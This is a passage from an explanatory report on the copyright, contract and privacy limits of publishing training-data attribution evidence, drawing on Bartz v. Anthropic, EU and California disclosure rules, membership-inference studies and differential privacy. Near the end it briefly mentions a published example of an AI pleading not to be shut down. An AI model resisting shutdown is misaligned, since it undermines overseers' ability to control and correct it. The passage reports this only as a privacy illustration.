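A company will usually have to rely on Article 4. It could argue that it still needs the corpus because attribution is itself a form of mining, but if that argument fails, it has to delete its copies. It could keep a Merkle root, but could no longer prove that a document was included, because inclusion proofs need the documents. A lawsuit can also lead to deletion. The Bartz settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, subject to legal duties to preserve evidence, according to the Authors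 Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval Anthropic Copyright Settlement*.

### What each item exposes

| Item | Does it reproduce protected text? | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Yes | Infringement, unless a licence, quotation or fair use covers it |
| Excerpts | Usually | The same, with a better defence if they are short and credited |
| Identifiers | No | Showing that a particular work was used, or breaking a confidentiality term |
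| Hashes | No | The same, for anyone who holds the text |
| Scores | No | The same, if outsiders can recompute a document's row |
| Queries | Only if they borrow from a book or a licensed test | Infringement or breach of the test's licence |
| Code | Only if it includes other people's code | Breach of software licences |
| Weights and curvature data | Courts disagree | Distributing copies of memorised works |

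In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions about whether model weights contain copies of training data. London's High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the images it had learned from. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics because they had memorised the lyrics. A developer that releases weights so that outsiders can recompute attribution scores might therefore be distributing copies under the Munich court's approach but not the London court's.

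Scores, queries and code are the easiest items to release because copyright seldom prevents it. A developer that withholds them needs another reason, such as trade secrecy or the work of separating its code from internal systems.

### How a list of books became evidence

Identifiers reproduce no text, but rights holders can use them to find out whether their works were copied, which is otherwise hard to establish. For example, according to Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in the Bartz case, Anthropic downloaded over seven million copies of books from three pirate collections, Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. For LibGen and PiLiMi, it also downloaded catalogues with fields such as title, author and ISBN, the number that identifies an edition of a book.

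Anthropic objected that identifying the books it had downloaded and who owned them would be a nightmare. Judge Alsup disagreed in his *Order on Class Certification* (2025) and let the authors sue as a group. He ordered Anthropic to give the authors' lawyers the books' titles, authors, publishers and ISBNs, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025). He left out Books3 because its thinner records made the books too hard to identify, which gives developers little incentive to keep good records.

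The catalogues also contained hashes, according to the law firm Benesch. The authors' expert proposed computing many hashes across a claimant's book and comparing them, singly and in groups, with those of Anthropic's files. Like a Data Portrait, this method could match copies that differ by a few words. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) calls the plan fanciful, partly because someone would have to supply an electronic copy of every book.

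The parties agreed on a list of 482,460 books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Each has an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a timely US copyright registration. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before fees and costs. The court counted the books by registration number because each work on the list has only one. Owners receive no payment for works missing from the list but keep the right to sue over them.

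The case depended on how Anthropic had acquired and kept the books. A passage from a novel in a list of retrieved documents shows less about this, because the developer could have bought the book, licensed it or found the passage on a website. But some identifiers would reveal the source. A Common Crawl record also gives the date of the crawl, so a website that had already opted out of mining under Article 4 could use the record as evidence that the copying happened after the opt-out. A more precise identifier makes a document easier for readers to find, but it may also help the document's owner more in court.

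In the settlement, Anthropic states that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training corpus of any large language model it has released commercially. Outsiders can't confirm this, but an attribution study could contradict it, for instance by retrieving a passage with scanning errors found only in the LibGen copy. Anthropic therefore has a legal reason to be careful about publishing such passages, whether or not its statement is true.

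Published attribution evidence would also be easier to use in court than tests on the weights. Ertan and colleagues point out that the 2025 fair use ruling in Bartz rested entirely on documents and company admissions, with no technical analysis of how the model behaved. A developer's published list of retrieved documents would be close to an admission.

### What each side stands to lose

US law allows damages of $200 to $150,000 per work, without proof of loss, for works that meet the registration rules. At the top of that range, publishing one retrieved passage from each of ten registered books could in theory expose a developer to $1.5 million. Most claims would be worth far less, and a court that found fair use would award nothing. But a developer can't know the outcome in advance, and the benefit of publishing goes mostly to readers.

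Developers also argue that they can't remove the risk by paying for everything. Sag likewise argues that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. The US government also supports the fair use defence in the New York case, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

Rights holders reply that they can't ask for payment or bring a claim for works they don't know a developer used. The Bartz settlement supports them. By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 books (91.3%), and the Association of American Publishers later reported a rate of 92.77%. Few would have come forward without a list and the notices that the administrator sent to the people on it. One author objected to the settlement partly because it did not require Anthropic to credit sources in its models' answers. The court said this was outside the settlement's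 scope.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes neither side. In *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026), it warns that if training isn't fair use, only the richest companies may be able to afford it. It also warns that a blanket right to train would free developers from licence terms that require credit, and would encourage publishers to restrict access to their work.

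The New York case against OpenAI may change how much developers fear disclosure. OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to rule that training is fair use, and publishers asserting 10.8 million works were still waiting for a decision in November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If OpenAI wins outright, admitting that a book was in the corpus would carry much less legal risk, but a developer would still face risk from how it obtained the book and from its contracts.

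### Licences that forbid redistribution

A developer that licenses an archive usually buys permission to train on it and little else. Publishers have good reason to forbid redistribution, since anyone who could download the archive from an attribution study would not need to buy it. A licence may also include confidentiality terms under which even naming the publisher beside a retrieved document would be a breach.

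A contract term can forbid uses that copyright law would allow. In the UK, a term is unenforceable if it forbids non-commercial text and data mining, or quotation that meets the conditions of the quotation exception. EU law protects mining from such terms under Article 3 but not under Article 4, which is the rule most companies use. In the US, a licence can generally forbid uses that would otherwise be fair.

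Buying text through a third party can still lead to copyright and contract claims. Westlaw's owner had refused ROSS a licence, so ROSS bought from a third party thousands of "bulk memos" built from headnotes, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). Westlaw's owner sued for copyright infringement and interference with contract.

Developers can best address contract limits on publishing evidence before they sign a data license. A developer could ask for a clause that lets it print a few hundred words from each retrieved document, publish salted hashes of the whole archive, and show the full text to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. None of these would let a competitor train on the archive. Without the clause, the developer might have to list the top document for a query as "licensed reference work, entry withheld", and readers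 could not check anything about it.

### Inspection under a protective order

Courts can give outsiders access to training data without publishing it. In the New York case, the *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) set the terms on which newspapers' lawyers and experts could inspect data that Microsoft held. The order covers only post-training data, which developers use to refine a model after pretraining.

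The inspectors work in a secure room on a laptop that Microsoft supplies. They cannot bring in phones, cameras or drives, and Microsoft can watch from outside the room. They can run searches around the clock and ask for extra software, which they must license themselves and supply seven days in advance. They can write down statistics such as hits, file sizes and match scores, but not training text. If they need a passage for a court filing, they request a printout by filename, path and line numbers, and Microsoft has seven business days to produce it or object.

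An auditor given access to a pretraining corpus on a laptop in an inspection room could check that a retrieved document's text was genuine and that the document was in the files. With a document count for each source, the auditor could also judge the pool of candidate documents. The auditor could not check the attribution scores, because a laptop cannot compute gradients for a large model, and would have to trust that the files were the ones the model trained on.

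These rules would not help ordinary readers much, because Microsoft's data and any notes about it are restricted to "attorneys' eyes only". An auditor for an attribution study would need permission to publish at least a short verdict on each assertion, and a voluntary agreement could grant it.

### What developers already have to publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

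The template covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Developers name the large public datasets they used. For scraped data, they list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken, while smaller companies can list 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Developers report the total amount of text in one of three bands, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

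Suppose the invented developer had scraped two million domains. It would list 200,000 of them, and a small school's website would probably not be included. Even if it were, a reader would learn only that the developer took something from the site, since the worksheet might have been on a page that the crawler missed or the duplicate filter removed. The list also doesn't give each domain's share, so a reader couldn't use it to check whether the pool had the right proportion of school material.

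California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, the rough number of data points, the collection dates, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. A web corpus will nearly always include copyrighted material. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case was under way.

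| What an attribution audit needs | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text of a document | No | No |
| Whether one document was in the corpus | The domain or public dataset, at best | The dataset's source or owner |
| Proportions for checking the pool | Broad size bands | A rough count of data points |
| Scores, rankings and queries | No | No |

Both laws call for a general description of the data, and the AI Act directs the Commission to take trade secrets into account. The EU summary could still expose a false claim. If a developer quoted a document from a public dataset that made up a tenth of its corpus, but left that dataset out of its summary, readers would have reason to doubt either the quotation or the summary. Developers who publish attribution studies can go beyond the legal minimum at little extra risk, for example by publishing each listed domain's share of the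 corpus and of the pool.

### Openly licensed corpora

Most of these restrictions do not apply if the developer trains only on text it has permission to redistribute. Sindlinger and colleagues released their code, their models and 10 billion tokens of Common Corpus with grammatical annotations, about four times as much text as the pool Cohere kept private.

The main drawback of openly licensed text is that it can contain few of the facts researchers want to test. One team trained a model on a 5.6-billion-token sample of Common Corpus. Only 601 of the 7,731 facts in a standard test set had both halves mentioned together in more than ten passages of the sample. The model answered 3.6% of the test correctly, against 7.1% for the smallest GPT-2, which has about a third as many parameters but was trained on roughly 10 billion tokens of web text. Part of the gap is probably due to the amount of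 data, but openly licensed text also leans towards old books, patents and government filings. The team therefore also used Wikipedia for its tests on facts.

Open licences have conditions too. Wikipedia's requires anyone who reuses an article to credit it and to share adapted versions on the same terms. A developer who reproduces retrieved articles can easily comply by giving the title and a link. Wrong licence labels are harder to deal with. If someone uploads a copyrighted novel under a permissive licence they had no right to grant, a developer who reproduces it would be redistributing it without permission.

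Being able to download a corpus doesn't necessarily mean having permission to republish it. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo corpora consist largely of web pages, many of them under ordinary copyright. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report that the institute's search tool shows users 80 tokens around each match and up to 500 if they click through, which is nearly the length of Cohere's documents. They warn that the tool could make copyrighted material in the training data easier to find. The institute has accepted a legal risk that Cohere and Anthropic have so far avoided, which lets its readers check far more.

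## Privacy limits on release

Permission from a copyright owner doesn't cover the people a document mentions. Suppose the worksheet in the invented study is a pupil's completed copy, which her school put online by mistake. Her name and class are at the top, and her teacher has noted that she has dyslexia and needs extra time. The developer wants to show readers how the sheet works through percentages, but printing the whole sheet would also tell them about her dyslexia.

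A release can also do harm without showing any text, by revealing that somebody's document was in the corpus. This hardly matters for a Wikipedia article, which most readers would assume was included, but if the document is a letter that only a patient and a hospital should have, it would show that the letter had leaked. Someone who has the letter, or can guess its contents, might find its hash in a list of unsalted hashes or match the letter to its row of attribution scores.

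### Explanations that return training records

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, measured how much information leaks when a model's decisions are explained by showing the most influential training records, found with Koh and Liang's method. A training record often strongly influences the model's decision about that same record, so it may appear in its own explanation. Someone who submits a patient's record and gets it back then knows for certain that the patient was in the training data.

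The team tried this on photos of dogs and fish, hospital patients' records, and census records used to predict income. They chose logistic regression because it is simple enough to retrain without each record in turn, which let them measure influence exactly. The table shows the share of training records that appeared in their own explanations, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Training records | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
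|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Hospital patients | 2,000 | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Census | 2,000 | 10% | 21% | 28% |

With larger training sets the share fell, but slowly, and the number of exposed records kept rising.

Unusual records were often more exposed. Birds made up 0.6% of the photos, and 84% of them appeared in their own top five, compared with 24% of all photos. Every hospital patient under 10 also appeared in their own top five, but this group was only 0.2% of the data, or about four children per run. Differences between ethnic groups in the hospital data were mostly small. In the census data, 40% of Asian and Pacific Islander records appeared in their own top five, compared with 21% overall, 16% for Black people and 1% for people under 20. Shokri and colleagues point out that hardly anyone under 20 has a high income, so the model can predict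 those records without relying on any one of them. Exposure therefore seems to depend more on how hard a record is to predict than on how small its group is.

One test measured how much of the training set an outsider could recover by sending many queries and choosing each based on the earlier answers. The outsider could recover 1,790 of the 1,800 photos (99.4%), but only about 92 of the 2,000 census records (4.6%) and 81 of the 2,000 patient records (4.0%). The method can't recover more records than each record has features, and the photos had 2,048 features, while the census records had 104 and the patient records had 127.

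A second approach submitted each recovered record as a new query. It usually recovered little more than one cluster of records that pointed to each other. The largest clusters averaged 228 patients, 167 census records and 50 photos. About three quarters of the photos and census records never appeared in the top five for any training record, so this approach couldn't reach them. The team concludes that such explanations are "useful but cannot be considered safe".

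### What carries over to a one-off release

A developer that publishes the top ten documents for 80 queries shows at most 800 documents, or 0.016% of a pool of 5 million. Outsiders can't send follow-up queries, so the reconstruction results don't apply. Shokri and colleagues came closest to this situation when they fixed their queries in advance. After 1,000 random queries that each returned ten records, they recovered less than 2% of the photos and about 3% of the patients.

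Letting outsiders choose the queries is one of the best protections against a developer picking its own, but it also reintroduces the privacy risk. Someone could submit the opening of a hospital letter to see whether the rest came back. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting a limited number of queries before a deadline and rejecting any that name or describe a private person.

Queries about people are risky even when the developer writes them. In *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, Liu and Yang (2024) adapted influence functions to find the training texts behind personal information in a model's answers. A developer could use this method to remove such texts. But publishing the most influential documents for an answer that contains somebody's phone number might reveal the page the number came from.

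The percentages in the table don't apply to language models. The team's models had at most a few thousand training records, while a language model is trained on many millions of documents, each with a much smaller share of the influence. Unusual documents may well remain more exposed than ordinary ones, but nobody seems to have measured this for attribution evidence from a language model.

In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) studied the related problem of whether an attacker can identify the texts used to fine-tune a model. Their attack detected 14.0% of those texts, compared with 1.8% for earlier methods, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other texts. The leak comes from the model itself, so a developer that releases weights for checking takes on this risk before publishing any documents.

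In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer uses private images to choose which public images to train on. Each public image gets a score for how well it suits the private set, and the team tried to work out from these scores which images were in that set. The attacks worked well when the score was a public image's similarity to the closest private image. When the score was an influence score averaged over the whole private set, individual images were fairly safe in large sets but not in small ones.

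The queries in an attribution study correspond to the private images in *Curation Leaks*. A developer might use real users' conversations as queries, keep them secret and publish only the scores. *Curation Leaks* suggests that the scores could still reveal whose conversations they were, especially because a score matrix has a separate column for each query instead of an average across queries.

### When a hash counts as personal data

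Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means any information about a living person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. In its January 2025 draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, treats pseudonymised data (data with names replaced by codes) as personal if additional information could link it to someone, even when a different organisation holds that information.

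The EU's Court of Justice took a narrower view in September 2025, holding that pseudonymised data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. It depends on whether the recipient can realistically identify the people. In that case, the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing EU banks, had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The comments were still personal data for the Board, which could look up the codes.

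A developer that keeps the corpus is in the same position as the Single Resolution Board. No EU court appears to have ruled on attribution evidence, so several entries in this table are inferences from the 2025 ruling.

| Item | Is it personal data in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Full text and excerpts | Yes, if someone could identify a living person from them |
| Identifiers | Yes, if they lead to such a text |
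| Unsalted hashes of such texts | Yes for the developer, and probably for anyone who can obtain or guess the text |
| Salted hashes of such texts | Yes for the developer, but probably not for others while the salt is secret |
| Scores of such texts | Yes for the developer, and perhaps for anyone who can recompute them |
| Queries | Yes, if they concern an identifiable person or come from a real user's conversation |
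| Weights | It depends on how easily someone could extract personal data from them |

A developer may still publish personal data if it has a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the person, and publishes no more than its purpose requires. The pupil's name adds nothing to the evidence about percentages, so the developer would struggle to justify printing it. Publishing the teacher's note would need a further exception because the note is health information.

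The US has no general federal privacy law, and the main risk there is making a misleading claim about privacy. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, warned in 2012 and again in 2024 that hashing doesn't make data anonymous. A developer that called its list of hashes "anonymised" could face an FTC deception case, even if publishing the list was otherwise legal.

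### Text that was already public

Most retrieved documents come from public web pages, but privacy law may still limit printing them. California's privacy law exempts much of the information that people have made public themselves, while the GDPR has no such general exemption.

In 2014, a Spanish man's request that Google remove links to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property reached the Court of Justice. The court held that Google could have to remove the links from the results for his name, even if the newspaper could lawfully keep the pages online, partly because a search for a name gathers scattered information into a profile. The top ten documents for a question about a named person might do the same, unlike the top ten for "What is 15% of 80?"

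Republishing a text in a research paper can also change what it reveals. Grosse and colleagues published an AI's plea not to be shut down alongside highly ranked training passages, including an account of chronic illness. That account may be fiction, but a real patient's blog post could rank just as highly. Perhaps only a few dozen people had read the post, and the patient might not want it reprinted in a widely read paper to explain why an AI pleaded not to be shut down.

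### Redaction with a commitment to the original

Removing names from web text often fails to protect privacy, because anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the page. For example, readers might recover the username and date that Ruis and colleagues removed from one document, because the team also named the public dataset it came from. To hide who wrote a page, a developer has to withhold the page's identifier and probably some distinctive sentences too.

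A redacted document also no longer matches its hash. To keep the remaining text verifiable, the developer can split the document into pieces before committing to the corpus, hash each piece with its own salt, and combine the hashes in a small Merkle tree. Suppose the worksheet has four pieces and the developer combines their hashes with the same toy hash as before, the last two digits of 3 times the left hash plus 7 times the right.

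1. The pupil's name (24) and the teacher's note (58): 3 × 24 + 7 × 58 = 478, which gives 78.
2. The method (91) and the sums (82): 3 × 91 + 7 × 82 = 847, which gives 47.
3. The whole worksheet: 3 × 78 + 7 × 47 = 563, which gives 63.

The developer publishes the method and the sums with their salts, and only the number 78 for the rest. A reader can calculate 47 and then 63, and follow the ordinary inclusion proof from there to the root of the corpus. This shows that the visible text is genuine and that the developer fixed the hidden text before the study began. An auditor or a court can later see the hidden pieces and check that they match.

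If a developer redacts a training document before release, auditors can't recompute its published score. The developer can partly make up for this by also scoring the redacted version, since anyone with the weights and curvature data can check that score. If a worksheet scores 0.060 in full and 0.058 without the name and note, the hidden text probably had little effect on its ranking.

A person should also read the documents before publication. Reading 800 documents of about 380 words each takes roughly 20 hours. Reading the 40,000 query-document pairs that support the negative half of Cohere's finding could take about 1,000 hours, so a developer would have to rely on software to find the names, and software misses some.

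### Describing or withholding documents

A developer can replace a document with a description, such as "completed school worksheet on percentages, with a teacher's note". A vague enough description protects the pupil well, but readers can no longer check the text or look for another reason why the document scored highly. It helps if someone outside the company writes the description after reading the original under a confidentiality agreement.

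The developer could also leave out rare documents, which are probably the most revealing. This could hide the most important evidence, since Cohere's conclusion would be wrong if reasoning depended on very rare documents. Queries about small communities would also lose more of their evidence than other queries. At a minimum, the developer should mark each omitted document's place in the ranking and give its score, so that readers can see how many are missing and how high they ranked.

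Withholding the most exposed documents may not protect the people whose documents remain. When Wahdany and colleagues removed the most exposed images from a private set, the scores still leaked information because other images then became exposed. Those scores were based on the closest image and work differently from influence scores, so the result may not carry over to them.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy is the standard way to decide how much noise to add to a release. It requires that

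Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

where D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, M is the process that produces the release, and O is any set of possible results. A person's record can therefore change the probability of a given result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

The noise has to be large enough to hide the most influential record that could occur, and influence scores have extreme outliers. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) calculated the influence of 100 training images on one prediction by a small image classifier. Most scores were around 0.00001, but a few were around 10. Noise large enough to hide a score of 10 would obscure nearly all the others. Capping the gradients lowers the worst case, but the noise still exceeded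 the average score in the paper's tests. The gap may be larger or smaller for language models.

Weaker guarantees can still stop known attacks. In one of Wahdany and colleagues' experiments, with 1,000 private images and averaged influence scores, the attack found every private image while wrongly flagging 1% of others. At the same error rate, it found 33.2% of the private images when noise with ε = 100 was added, and 1.7% with ε = 10, close to the 1% expected from guessing. But ε = 10 still allows one image to change the probability of a released result by a factor of about 22,000, so it guarantees very little against a better attack. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed attempts to add such noise to other kinds of explanation and found that protecting privacy always worsened either the explanations or the model's accuracy.

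Statistics over the whole pool need much less noise than individual scores do. If the developer caps every score at 10 standard deviations from its column's average, one document among 5 million can change a correlation between two queries by at most 10 × 10 / 5,000,000, or 0.00002. The combined change across all 3,160 correlations among 80 queries is at most √3,160 × 0.00002, or about 0.0011. By the standard formula, with ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, each correlation needs noise of about 0.006, which would hardly affect the comparison between 0.32 for slope questions and 0.06 for factual ones. The calculation treats the model and the column averages as fixed, so it ignores what they reveal about a document. Capping would also change correlations that depend on a few extreme scores. Even so, privacy gives a developer good reason to withhold individual scores but little reason to withhold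 correlations.

### Withdrawing a document after publication

The pupil's parents may find the worksheet only after the developer has published it. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, and an organisation normally has a month to respond. If it has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the request. Scientific research is exempt when erasure would seriously impair the work, but losing one document out of 800 rarely would.

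The developer can delete the text from its website but can't recall copies that readers have saved. Published hashes are less of a problem if the developer planned for withdrawal by keeping the salt for the pupil's name secret. It can then delete the name and the salt, which leaves a hash that is useless for testing guesses. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, said in 2018 that a similar approach to blockchains, whose entries nobody can delete, comes close to the effect of erasure. The root of the corpus stays valid, and readers can still check every other document. But nobody can check the hidden name again, and if the developer also has to delete the method and the sums, an auditor can no longer rescore the worksheet.

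People can ask for their text to be withdrawn only if they know it is in the corpus. Marone and Van Durme recommend lookup tools that run on the user's own computer, so that people can search for personal details without sending them to anyone. But strangers could use the same tools to search for someone else's details. The developer could instead check each person's identity and answer them privately about their own documents. Fu and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of release, because the answer may depend freely on the person's own record and only has to protect everyone else's.

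A dishonest developer could also use withdrawals as an excuse to remove the tax leaflet, which contains the answer to the percentage query, by claiming that somebody had requested it. To prevent this, the developer can keep a public log of the query, rank, score and date of each withdrawal, and an outside auditor can confirm that each request was real. The log should omit the requester's name and reason. For a query about a named person, even the rank and date could reveal who made the request, so the developer should record only the number of documents withdrawn.
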